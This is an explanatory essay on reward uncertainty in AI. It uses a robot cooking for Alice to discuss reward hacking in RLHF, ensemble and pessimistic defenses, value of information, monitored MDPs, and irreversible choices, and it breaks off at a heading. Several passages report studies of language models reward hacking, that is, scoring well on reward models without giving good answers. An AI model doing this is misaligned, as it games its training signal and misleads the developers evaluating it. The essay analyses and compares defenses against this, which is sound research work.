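In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers and then train a language model to score well on it. Researchers call it reward hacking when the language model finds answers that score well without being good. A common defense is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately, often from different random starting points. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are the main way of measuring how uncertain a reward model is.

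*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. It points out that the mean is not a conservative choice, since one member that overrates an answer still pulls up the score. Even so, the mean can reduce reward hacking, because errors that differ between members partly cancel. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the variance of the mean's error:

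Var = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Here J is the number of members, σ² is the variance of each member's error, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging five members reduces the error variance to one fifth of a single member's. If the correlation is 0.5, the fraction is 0.6 with five members and stays above 0.5 however many are added.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for independently drawn reward models. As the number of reward models n grows, the language model's true reward approaches what training on a perfect reward model would give. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many reward models halves it.

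This gain is consistent with the averaging theorem. The ensemble's mean is a better estimate of R̄ than a single, noisy reward model. A language model would benefit just as much from training on one reward model that produced the same averaged scores.

The members of real ensembles are not fully independent. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members differed from pretraining onwards, not just in their final training. Some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar mistakes. Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal such mistakes. For instance, if every member overrates long answers by the same amount, a penalty for disagreement does not correct the error.

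### The optimizer's curse

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated, even if its estimates are right on average. This is called the optimizer's curse. If a hundred dishes are all worth 5 and the robot's estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the dish with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 7.5. The overestimate grows with the number of options. Afrin and Shihab show that, for errors without heavy tails, the expected overestimate of the highest-scoring of K answers is at most √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the ensemble's error, apart from any error that affects all the answers equally. With K = 32, the limit is 2.6 for one judge whose errors have variance 1, and 1.2 for five such judges with independent errors.

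A risk-neutral agent can correct for the curse by pulling noisy estimates towards its prior. Suppose the robot reads a review that rates a new dish 6.5, while new dishes are worth 5 on average, with a variance of 1. If reviews have an error variance of 4, the robot should expect the dish to be worth 5.3 and make the omelette instead. If their error variance is only 0.25, it should expect 6.2 and try the new dish. The correction can change the choice because it lowers the estimate for the new dish but not for the omelette, whose value the robot knows. If the robot had the same prior for every dish and all its estimates were equally noisy, the correction would not change how the dishes rank.

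A robot that turns down the new dish for this reason is still maximizing expected reward. But 6.5 is already the robot's best estimate of the eel's value, so only a dislike of spread would make the robot prefer the omelette. If the robot could ask Alice first, it would have another reason to hold back that doesn't require risk aversion, because her answer could change its choice. A designer can test whether an agent is risk-averse by observing what it chooses after it has corrected its estimates and has nobody to ask.

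Experiments on pessimistic rules often mix risk aversion with the correction for noisy estimates. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) simulate a choice between three options in which the worst option has the noisiest estimate. A method that ignores the noise does worse than choosing at random 39 percent of the time, while a method that accounts for it does so 0.15 percent of the time. A risk-neutral agent with a sensible prior would also give the noisy estimate less weight.

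### Pessimistic ensembles in practice

Banerjee and colleagues also compare averaging and pessimism most directly. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the mean score of ten reward models, 80 times with a standard penalty for moving away from the starting model and 80 times with a penalty that grew with the reward models' disagreement. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward. With the standard penalty, 29 percent of runs ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 5 percent with the disagreement penalty. The average reward was statistically the same (0.31 and 0.34).

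The risk also fell in the six other comparisons, which used scores from prompted language models instead of an ensemble. In one of them it fell only from 48 to 41 percent. Some of this reduction may come from staying closer to the starting model. In the theorem that supports the method, the cautious policy is never allowed to move farther from that model than the standard policy is.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results. It compares training on one reward model with training on the mean of three minus a variance penalty. The table gives the percentage of answers that a stronger model preferred to a human-written reference.

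| Task and language model | Before this training | One reward model | Three with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

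On summaries, where ordinary training helped, the penalty removed some or all of the gain. On instructions, where ordinary training did harm, the penalized models ended up about where they had started. This is roughly what we would expect of insurance, except that the smallest model ended up worse than it started. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the penalty, because the three reward models were smaller, to keep the total size the same, and no run used their plain mean.

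Afrin and Shihab did include the plain mean when they used five judges to choose the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems. The chosen answer was correct 10.0 percent of the time with the mean and 10.8 percent with either the minimum or a penalty for disagreement, a difference well within the margin of error. Using all five judges instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average. The model that wrote the answers got only 3 percent of them right, so the test could have missed a modest advantage for pessimism.

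*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies a penalty without an ensemble, by subtracting a measure of how unfamiliar each answer is from a single reward model's score. On school math problems, with 512 candidate answers to choose from, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5 to 81.1 percent. However, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model did almost as well, at 80.3 percent. On harder reasoning problems from other fields, familiarity alone reached 22.1 percent, compared with 11.0 percent for the combination. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from relying less on a poor reward model.

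Pessimistic rules are still used, but they don't eliminate reward hacking. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), for example, takes the lowest estimate in an ensemble. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with new preference data. They tried using the latest reward model, the mean of the reward models' estimates, the minimum of those estimates, and a model with averaged weights. Some reward hacking remained after the fourth round with every method.

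### Whether to build in risk aversion

The most obvious objection to penalizing risk is that it can make an agent too cautious. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway because something could go wrong. A penalty also counts Alice's dislike of risk twice if the rewards already include that dislike in how much she values each outcome.

Another objection is that nothing in the agent's beliefs determines how cautious it should be. Hahami and colleagues suggest tying the variance penalty to the strength of the penalty developers already use for moving away from the starting model, but they acknowledge that the two need not match. From a different starting point, they derive a formula that adds the variance term instead of subtracting it, so even the sign depends on the designer's aims. They also calculate that estimating the variance from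 five reward models gives a typical error of about 71 percent.

In practice, researchers often tune the penalty. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method by checking results against the stronger model that stood in for the true reward. A developer who doesn't know the true reward can't do this directly. In one set of tests by Yu and colleagues, accuracy ranged from 72.5 to 81.0 percent depending on the penalty's weight.

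Risk-averse rules can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose that under the same two candidates, fish is worth 10 or 0, mushrooms are worth 0 or 10, and the omelette is now worth only 4 either way. The robot could toss a coin and cook fish on heads and mushrooms on tails. This plan has an expected value of 5 under either candidate, so a worst-case robot prefers it to the omelette. But if the coin lands heads, the plan calls for fish, which could be worth 0, so the robot switches to the omelette even though it has learned nothing about Alice from the toss.

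A robot that subtracts half the standard deviation changes its mind in the same way. A robot that maximizes expected reward values the fish, the mushrooms and the coin toss at 5 each, so it has no reason to switch. A risk-averse robot can avoid the reversal by committing to its plan in advance, but it then has to cook a dish it would no longer choose under its own rule.

Defenders of risk aversion reply that the agent's probabilities may be wrong. Hahami and colleagues' cautious formula can be interpreted this way, with an adversary that shifts the probabilities towards low rewards and incurs a larger penalty the further it moves them. In the dinner example, the eel is better only if the chance that it is worth 12 is above 5/11, or about 0.45, so a small error in the prior could make it the wrong choice. But errors can go either way. If the true chance is 0.4, cooking the eel loses 0.6 on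 average compared with the omelette, and if it is 0.6, it gains 1.6. If both errors are equally likely, the robot should still cook the eel.

This reply is stronger when the agent has searched through many options without correcting for the optimizer's curse, because it has then probably overestimated its top choice. In principle, an agent with a good prior that corrects its estimates and asks when it can would get much of the same protection without risk aversion. A designer who doubts that the agent will do all this well may still want a safety margin. That margin protects only against possibilities included in the agent's list of candidates. If Alice is allergic to eggs and no candidate accounts for the allergy, the omelette is worth 6 under all of them, and even the worst-case robot will serve it.

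## Checking whether feedback can change the choice

Alice's robot is again choosing between fish (A), mushrooms (B) and an omelette (C), which are worth 10, 0 and 6 under R₁ and 0, 10 and 6 under R₂. R₁ and R₂ are equally likely. This time the robot may ask Alice which dish she loves before it cooks. If she answers truthfully, it cooks that dish and earns 10, whereas without an answer it makes the omelette and earns 6. A robot certain that the dishes are worth 5, 5 and 6 would make the omelette whatever she answered. Both robots maximize expected reward, so risk aversion does not explain the difference.

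### An average that moves with the evidence

Alice's answer violates the averaging theorem's condition because she is more likely to say "fish" under R₁. The agent still uses an average in its calculation, but that average now changes as the agent learns.

1. Let h_t be everything the agent has seen and done up to step t, including its action at that step. Under policy π, the expected reward at step t is Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_h P(h_t | π, θ) R(s_t, a_t; θ).
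2. By Bayes' rule, P(θ) × P(h_t | π, θ) = P(h_t | π) × b_t(θ), where b_t is the agent's posterior after h_t.
3. Substituting this gives Σ_h P(h_t | π) R̄_t(s_t, a_t), where R̄_t(s, a) = Σ_θ b_t(θ) R(s, a; θ) is the average under the posterior at step t.

A policy's value is therefore the expected discounted sum of R̄_t, where the average is recomputed at each step. If no observation is informative, b_t stays at the prior, R̄_t always equals R̄, and the averaging theorem applies.

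Since the agent's actions can affect what it will believe later, it has to plan over its own future beliefs:

V(s, b) = max_a [ R̄_b(s, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | s, a, b) V(s′, b_o) ]

Here o is the next observation, which includes the next state s′, and b_o is the posterior after o. The first term is the average reward under the agent's current belief. The second term accounts for each belief the agent might hold next and the best it could do with that belief.

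One shortcut is to update the belief, plan as if the current average objective were final, and repeat this at every step. The agent then learns from whatever it happens to see, but it never gives up reward to get information, because it always plans as if it will learn nothing more.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected reward from choosing after an observation instead of before it:

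VOI = Σ_o P(o) × max_a E[R(a) | o] − max_a E[R(a)]

For an agent that maximizes expected reward, free information never has a negative value.

1. Take any action a. Its expected reward before the observation is the average of its expected rewards afterwards: E[R(a)] = Σ_o P(o) × E[R(a) | o].
2. After each observation, the best action is worth at least as much as a. The average value of the best action is therefore at least E[R(a)].
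3. This holds for every a, including the action the agent would have chosen without the observation, so VOI ≥ 0.

Schwarz writes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The value of feedback is zero only if some action is best after every possible observation, since the agent could then have chosen that action at the start.

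The statistician I. J. Good published the proof in a short note in 1967. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* traces the idea back through Savage's work in the 1950s to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. It also presents Paul Graves's extension to evidence that shifts the agent's probabilities without making anything certain, as when the robot half hears Alice's answer from the next room.

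The table applies the formula to the dinner. Alice names one of the two dishes, and her answer is right with the same probability whichever dish she loves.

| How often the answer is right | Value of the dish she names | Value of the omelette | Robot's expected reward | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 80% | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 60% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

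An answer that is right 60 percent of the time is informative, since it moves the robot's probability for the named dish from 0.5 to 0.6. But the omelette is still as good as anything else, so the robot gains nothing from asking. In general, an answer that is right with probability q ≥ 0.5 is worth the larger of 10q − 6 and zero.

The omelette is the best choice for any belief between 0.4 and 0.6, so an answer that leaves the robot's belief in this range has no value. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, describes the general pattern that when finitely many actions are worth considering, each is best over a region of beliefs. Information that barely moves a belief inside such a region is therefore worthless. Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, discuss a consequence that Radner and Stiglitz published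 in 1984. If the first small amount of information is worth nothing and a large amount is worth something, information must have increasing returns over some range.

The dinner has this property too. Suppose the robot can ask two people who know Alice, each of whom is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the other. They agree 52 percent of the time, and the dish they name then has an expected reward of 6.92. When they disagree, the robot makes the omelette. Its overall expected reward is 6.48, which is 0.48 more than it would get with one answer or none. A robot that evaluates one question at a time would ask neither person, while one that plans over its future beliefs would ask both if doing so reduced its reward by less than 0.48.

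Whitmeyer argues that these increasing returns depend on how we measure information. The 60 percent answer reduces Shannon entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, by 0.029 bits. Alice could provide the same expected amount of information by telling the robot the truth 2.9 percent of the time and otherwise keeping silent. This would be worth 0.12 on average, while the 60 percent answer is worth nothing. Whitmeyer proves that if the agent always gets the most useful observation for a given amount of information, even a very small amount has positive value and returns never increase. However, a robot can seldom choose its observations this freely.

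### Comparing sources of information

Some observations are better than others for every possible decision. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* studied a definition under which one experiment is more informative than another if it allows every level of risk that the other allows, whatever the losses are. In the modern form given in QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, every Bayesian decision maker can do at least as well with the more informative signal. This is equivalent to being able to produce the less informative signal by adding noise to the more informative one. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended the equivalence to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

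For example, if Alice's answer is right 80 percent of the time, reversing it at random one time in three gives an answer that is right 60 percent of the time. The robot can do this reversal itself, so the 80 percent answer is at least as valuable as the 60 percent answer in any decision. Good's result is the special case in which the less informative experiment reveals nothing.

Many pairs of observations have no such ranking. Suppose that if Alice loves mushrooms, she hums half the time when she sees them, and that otherwise she never hums. In the dinner example, listening for the hum is worth 1.5, less than the 80 percent answer. But if the omelette were worth 9 instead of 6, the 80 percent answer would be worthless, because the dish she names is worth only 8 on average. If the robot heard a hum, it would still know to cook mushrooms, so listening would be worth 0.25. A designer judging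 feedback therefore has to consider the decision it is supposed to improve as well as its accuracy.

### When free information does harm

Skyrms lists the assumptions behind Good's proof, including that the observation leaves the situation otherwise unchanged. Skyrms recounts a film scene in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it. Schwarz gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who first learns who the villain is, and so no longer enjoys the novel. Similarly, a robot planning a surprise dinner for Alice may spoil the surprise by asking what she wants. Schwarz also describes cases in which someone has predicted whether the agent will look and arranged the payoffs accordingly.

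The agent must also expect to update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. An agent that expects to draw the wrong conclusion from an answer may reasonably prefer not to hear it.

Finally, the proof assumes that the robot maximizes expected reward. If Alice's answer is right 80 percent of the time, the plan "ask, then cook what she names" is worth 8 under both candidates, so a worst-case robot prefers it to the omelette. But once Alice says "fish", the robot abandons the plan, as it did after the coin toss, and makes the omelette. It therefore gains nothing from an answer that would be worth 2 to an ordinary robot.

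### Three conditions for a change in present behavior

The possibility of learning changes what an agent does now only if all of the following conditions hold.

1. An informative observation is possible.
2. The observation could change a later choice.
3. The present action affects either what the agent will observe or how useful the later choice will be.

Suppose the robot cooks tonight and tomorrow, γ is 0.9, and the same three dishes are available both nights. The table gives the total expected reward for the two dinners, assuming the robot does the best it can tomorrow.

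| When the robot learns Alice's taste | Omelette tonight | Fish tonight | Choice tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 11.4 | 10.4 | Omelette |
| Tomorrow morning, whatever it cooks | 15.0 | 14.0 | Omelette |
| Only from her reaction to fish or mushrooms | 11.4 | 14.0 | Fish |

In the middle row, Alice has decided to tell the robot her favorite dish tomorrow morning. This changes tomorrow's dinner and raises the total by 3.6, but it doesn't change tonight's. The total for tonight's dish a is

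R̄(a) + γ Σ_o P(o) × max_a′ E[R(a′) | o]

and if a affects neither the observation nor tomorrow's options, the second term is the same for every a. Tonight, then, the robot behaves like one certain of R̄. Anyone who compared the two robots only on the first evening would conclude that uncertainty made no difference, and would find out otherwise on the second.

In the last row, the robot has to experiment. The fish is worth 1 less than the omelette tonight, but Alice's reaction to it is worth 4 tomorrow, so experimenting is better if γ is above 0.25. The robot would learn nothing from the omelette because Alice finds it equally good under both candidates.

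Tonight's dinner could also make tomorrow's choice less useful, for instance by using up the only fish. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an agent with an uncertain reward function as balancing three concerns: earning reward now, learning about the reward function, and staying able to act on what it learns. The paper rejects the simpler plan of learning everything about the reward function first. Under that plan, a household robot would have to find out how the walls should look before it could bake a cake.

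### Rewards that the agent sees after every action

In a multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly picks from the same set of actions and sees only the reward of the action it picked. Alice's two dinners are a small bandit if the robot sees her reaction to what she eats. Because the agent's choice determines what it learns, it has reason to try an action with a lower average reward if the result could improve enough later choices. It has no such reason at the last pick, because no choices remain. It also has none if it can see what every other action would have earned, because it then learns the same thing whatever it does.

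Many learning algorithms explore by optimism. They start with a high estimate of every action's reward and keep choosing the action with the highest estimate. This works only if the agent sees the reward, because seeing a low reward lowers the estimate and leads the agent to try something else.

### Rewards that the agent sees only sometimes

A monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, separates receiving a reward from seeing it. It consists of an ordinary MDP and a monitor, which has its own states, actions and rewards. After each step, the monitor shows the agent either the true reward or a symbol for "unobserved". Monitoring may reduce the agent's reward, for example when it calls a supervisor. The agent's goal is to maximize total reward, including rewards it doesn't see.

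*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) explains the difficulty with a corridor. A small coin lies at the left end, near the agent's starting point, and a large coin lies at the right end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push it at least once to learn this. An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins, so it takes the nearer one. Because it hasn't pushed the button, it sees no reward, so it has no reason to lower its estimate and keeps taking the small coin.

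An agent that represents its uncertainty explicitly can fail in the same way. In posterior sampling, the agent draws one candidate from its posterior, takes the best action for that candidate, and then updates the posterior. Parisi and colleagues point out that such an agent may never pay for an observation, because paying is not the best action under any single candidate. In the dinner example, it would cook fish or mushrooms at random and never buy an answer from Alice, even at a price of 1.

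The solution is to explore and earn reward at separate times. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. When the lowest count is too small relative to the logarithm of the time elapsed, the agent heads for the state with that count and tries the corresponding action. Otherwise it takes the action it currently values most.

They tested this in small grid worlds with a coin worth 1 and distracting coins worth 0.1. Each world had an ordinary version with visible rewards and five versions with different monitors. One monitor randomly hid nonzero rewards half the time. The other four deducted 0.2 per step for seeing rewards, and the agent had to ask, switch on a monitor, find the right expert, or complete a sequence of penalized actions. Over 100 runs per setting, the new method was the only one of five to find the best policy in the vast majority of runs for all worlds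 and monitors. Optimism worked very well when moves were predictable and all rewards were visible, but randomly hiding half of the rewards misled the agent. The new method's weakness is that it tries everything, whether or not the result could change its choice, so it may incur penalties that outweigh the value of the information.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) improved on these results with an agent that models the world and the monitor. In some episodes the agent tries to see rewards it has never seen, and in the rest it tries to earn as much reward as it can. It did better than the 2024 method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five. In one test, telling the agent in advance how the monitor works reduced the steps it needed by about 30 percent. The paper also proves an upper limit on how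 long the agent performs poorly. This limit grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward, so it is twenty times as high when ρ is 0.05 as when ρ is 1. The paper shows in a simpler setting that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

If the agent can never see some rewards, it can't learn them by exploring. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of an agent that can reach gold by going up, while going left leads to either a treasure chest or a snake, and the agent never sees which. Their algorithm applies the worst-case rule only where feedback can't help, so here it assumes the snake and takes the gold. With the rewards from their experiments (0.1 for gold, 1 for the chest and −10 for the snake), an agent that maximizes expected reward would go left if it gave the chest a probability above about 0.92. We can't tell from the experiments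 which rule is better, because the hidden rewards in them really were −10.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the tables of earlier work with neural networks. Their simulated robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and -1 for watering a wet one, and it can give up 0.2 to see its reward at a given step. A robot that learned a model of the rewards soon stopped asking for monitoring. Another robot asked for it at every step because it treated every unseen reward as zero, and so valued watering a dry plant at 0.8 with monitoring and 0 without. Constant requests for feedback therefore don't prove that an agent is uncertain about its objective.

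In another version, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room. It watered the plants in the right half almost as well, because they looked the same as those in the left. But when the right half also contained cacti, which it should not water, it watered them about as often as the plants. It never saw the penalty for watering cacti, so it had no feedback to correct the mistake.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then trained 500 reward models and had the robot plan for the worst few in each random sample. This cautious robot had seen plants and cacti in the garden, but not certain new species. It watered one of the new species a fifth as often as the original robot did, and kept watering the familiar plants. The caution came from the decision rule, since the robot would never learn anything about the new species.

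Feedback during training may also end when people start to use the system. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) gives a small decision process in which the best policy can depend on whether the agent sees its actual rewards or relies on a learned model of them. The relevant feedback is therefore what the agent will get once it is in use.

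### Questions that cost something

In principle, an agent should ask a person a question if the value of the answer exceeds the harm of the interruption. If the annoyance to Alice counts as a loss of 1, the robot should ask when her answer would be perfect or 80 percent reliable, but not when it would be 60 percent reliable.

Researchers now apply this rule to language models that act for users. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared it with methods such as asking whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold, using a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative, by up to 1.36 points of utility when asking a question carried a high penalty. The value of information depends on the stakes, which a fixed threshold can't take into account, and it falls to zero when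 every answer would lead to the same action.

Another approach is to choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) measures a question's usefulness this way. This can favor irrelevant questions. If Alice's favorite napkin color is equally likely to be any of four, learning it provides two bits of information, compared with one bit for her favorite dish. But if the drawer contains only white napkins, knowing her favorite color can't change which napkin she gets. The paper's system asks questions when a tool call fails because information is missing, which keeps them closer to what the task requires. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that methods for learning rewards will need to ask relevant questions at the right time, and choosing questions by a full calculation of their value would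 achieve both.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of the answer, and accounts for the possibility that the user may be able to correct the agent afterwards. Suppose Alice can send back a dish she doesn't like, with a penalty of 1 for replacing it. The robot can then guess fish and expect a reward of (10 + 9) / 2 = 9.5. A perfect answer in advance raises this only to 10, so the answer's value falls from 4 to 0.5, and a question with a penalty of 1 is no longer worth asking. The robot is just as uncertain as before, but it now does better to act first and learn from her response. It also gives up the omelette, which a robot certain of R̄ would still make.

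### Rewards that the agent never perceives

An agent may never directly perceive whether it has achieved its goal. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives the example of a person in Dominica who donates money to prevent malaria in Africa. The donor doesn't see whether the money saves anyone, but could learn something about this by investigating. Kosoy distinguishes such cases from those in which no investigation could help.

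In Kosoy's example of the hopeless case, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which, and the two states look exactly alike. It can't do better than guess, so it behaves as if both states were worth one half. The averaging theorem applies here for as long as the agent runs.

More generally, Kosoy shows that we can replace an unseen reward with its expected value given everything the agent has observed, which is the moving average R̄_t from above, without changing any policy's expected total. The replacement does change the agent's regret relative to an agent that knew the truth from the start. In the hopeless case with γ = 0.9 and a first reward of one half, the uncertain agent expects a total of 5, while an informed one would expect 9.5. If we measured both agents by the replaced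 reward, we would see no shortfall, although the uncertain agent would still be losing 4.5. A designer can therefore use the average to predict what the agent will do, but not to measure how much reward it loses by not knowing the truth.

The other case includes rewards that the agent can estimate by experiment. Kosoy imagines a machine that uses levers outside a closed box to make paperclips inside it. The machine can open a shutter to look in, but this makes the equipment move chaotically and ruins the work. It has to look occasionally to learn which levers work, but keep the shutter closed most of the time so that the paperclips survive. Kosoy proves that, under certain conditions, such an agent can bring its average regret per step towards zero as γ approaches 1. The guarantee weakens as the experiments take longer. It also requires the reward to depend only on differences that some experiment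 could detect, which rules out the two states that look exactly alike.

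## Checking whether an action closes off later options

Learning what Alice wants helps her robot only if it can still act on the answer. Suppose the robot serves the last fish tonight. If it learns tomorrow that she loves mushrooms, it can still cook them for her, but if it learns that she wanted the fish saved for her birthday, it can no longer save it. Economists studied this problem in the 1970s, mostly for decisions about building on wild land, which people can seldom restore afterwards.

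### Building on a meadow

Suppose Alice owns a meadow, and her robot can build holiday cabins on it this year, next year or never. Each year the cabins stand is worth 4 under R₁, where she enjoys them, and −3 under R₂, where she misses the meadow. Each candidate has a probability of one half, so the cabins are worth 0.5 a year on average. The empty meadow is worth 0. Only two years count, without discounting.

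| Does the robot learn Alice's preference before year two? | Can it remove the cabins? | Build now | Wait | Best choice now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 1 | 0.5 | Build |
| No | No | 1 | 0.5 | Build |
| Yes | Yes | 2.5 | 2 | Build |
| Yes | No | 1 | 2 | Wait |

A robot that will learn nothing gets 0.5 in each year if it builds now, but only in the second year if it waits. Whether the cabins can be removed makes no difference, because the robot would never have a reason to remove them.

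If Alice reveals her preference after the first year and removal is free, building now yields an average of 0.5 in year one. In year two it yields 4 under R₁ and 0 under R₂, where the robot removes the cabins, for an average total of 2.5. If the cabins have to stay, a robot that has already built can't act on her answer, and the average total is 1. A robot that waited can build under R₁ and leave the meadow alone under R₂, for an average total of 2.

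A robot certain of R̄ builds immediately in all four cases. The uncertain robot chooses differently in year one only when it expects to learn and cannot undo its action. The OECD makes a similar point in a text on cost-benefit analysis, where it says that uncertainty and irreversibility call for a different decision rule only if there is also an opportunity to learn more.

Both conditions can hold to a degree. If Alice will reveal her preference with probability q, waiting is worth 2q + 0.5(1 − q), which exceeds 1 when q is above one third. If she will certainly reveal it but removing the cabins lowers the payoff by k, where k is at most 3, building now is worth 2.5 − k/2, so the robot should wait if k is more than 1.

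### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental harm can, in important cases, lower the net benefit of an activity and justify restricting it. The economist Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. Under what economists now call the irreversibility effect, someone who expects to learn more before making later choices will commit to less today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested this on human subjects and found strong support for it.

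Arrow and Fisher called the gain from keeping the decision open quasi-option value. If B is the benefit of having the cabins in year two, then

QOV = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

For the meadow, this is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. It is the value of information, calculated as in the dinner examples, assuming the robot has not built yet. Once the robot has built cabins it can't remove, the same information has no value.

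Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe this quantity as a shadow tax on development. A planner who forgets that more information is coming compares 1 for building with 0.5 for waiting, and builds. Subtracting 1.5 from the value of building leaves −0.5, so the planner waits, which is also the best choice under a full calculation. Fisher and Hanemann write that cost-benefit analyses commonly replace uncertain benefits with their averages, which biases decisions towards building too early. Under the averaging theorem, an agent that will learn nothing can make the same substitution.

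The tax doesn't rule out every irreversible action. In the meadow, building now gains 0.5 in year one but has a one-half chance of losing 3 in year two. The expected loss of 1.5 is larger than the gain, so the robot waits. If a festival made the cabins worth 2 more in the first year, the gain would be 2.5 and the robot should build, even though it can't undo the work. The size of the good outcome in year two doesn't affect this comparison, because a robot that waited would build then anyway. If the cabins were worth 40 that year under R₁ instead of 4, both totals would rise by 18.

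Finance has a similar concept, the value of being able to postpone an investment, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed in the 1990s. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that this value is equivalent to quasi-option value, but the meadow is a counterexample. Being able to postpone raises the best total from 1 to 2, so it is worth 1, while the quasi-option value is 1.5. Fisher's derivation cancels terms that match only if waiting is best both with and without learning. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, correctly defines quasi-option value as the value of learning for someone who has preserved the land, and Dixit and Pindyck's measure as the net value of preserving it. If a designer adds an "option value" to a robot's reward without knowing which of the two it is, the robot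 may count the first year's lost income twice.

### When only the action itself brings information

So far, Alice has revealed her preference regardless of what the robot did, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. Under dependent learning, the robot finds out her preference only by building, and this strengthens the case for building something. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. Research on the medicinal properties of wild plants is independent learning, because it can go ahead without anyone clearing the land.

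The best policy then depends on how many cabins the robot must build before Alice can tell whether she likes them. Suppose she can tell once it has built a fraction f of them, and these have to stay. The total is 0.5f + 2 − 1.5f, or 2 − f. If one cabin out of ten is enough, the total is 1.9, compared with 1 for building all ten now and 0.5 for waiting without learning her preference. If Alice has to see all ten, the robot should build them all, since waiting would teach it nothing.

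If a robot can learn whether Alice minds broken vases only by breaking one, its best action might be to break one as a test. Irreversibility makes the test harder to justify but doesn't rule it out. A designer who wants the robot to ask Alice first has to give it a way to communicate with her.

### Preferring a longer menu

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, approached the subject from the opposite direction and asked what we can infer from a person who likes to keep options open. The person chooses among sets of options, or menus, and later picks one item from the chosen menu. Kreps considers people who never prefer a shorter menu to a longer one that contains it, and who may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. The theorem shows that such a person chooses as if uncertain about future tastes. The economist Sadowski writes the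 representation as

V(A) = Σₛ μ(s) × max_{x ∈ A} uₛ(x)

where A is a menu, s is a possible future taste, and μ(s) is its weight.

Under the earlier dinner values, a kitchen stocked with only fish or only mushrooms is worth 5. A kitchen with both is worth 10 to a robot that will learn Alice's taste before it cooks, but only 5 to a robot certain of R̄, which needs just one of the two ingredients. Only the first robot would therefore pay extra for the second ingredient, so this purchase distinguishes the robots even though their choice of a single dish does not.

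The theorem says "as if", and because of the common-scale problem, the choices don't identify a unique set of beliefs.

### When learning does not favor flexibility

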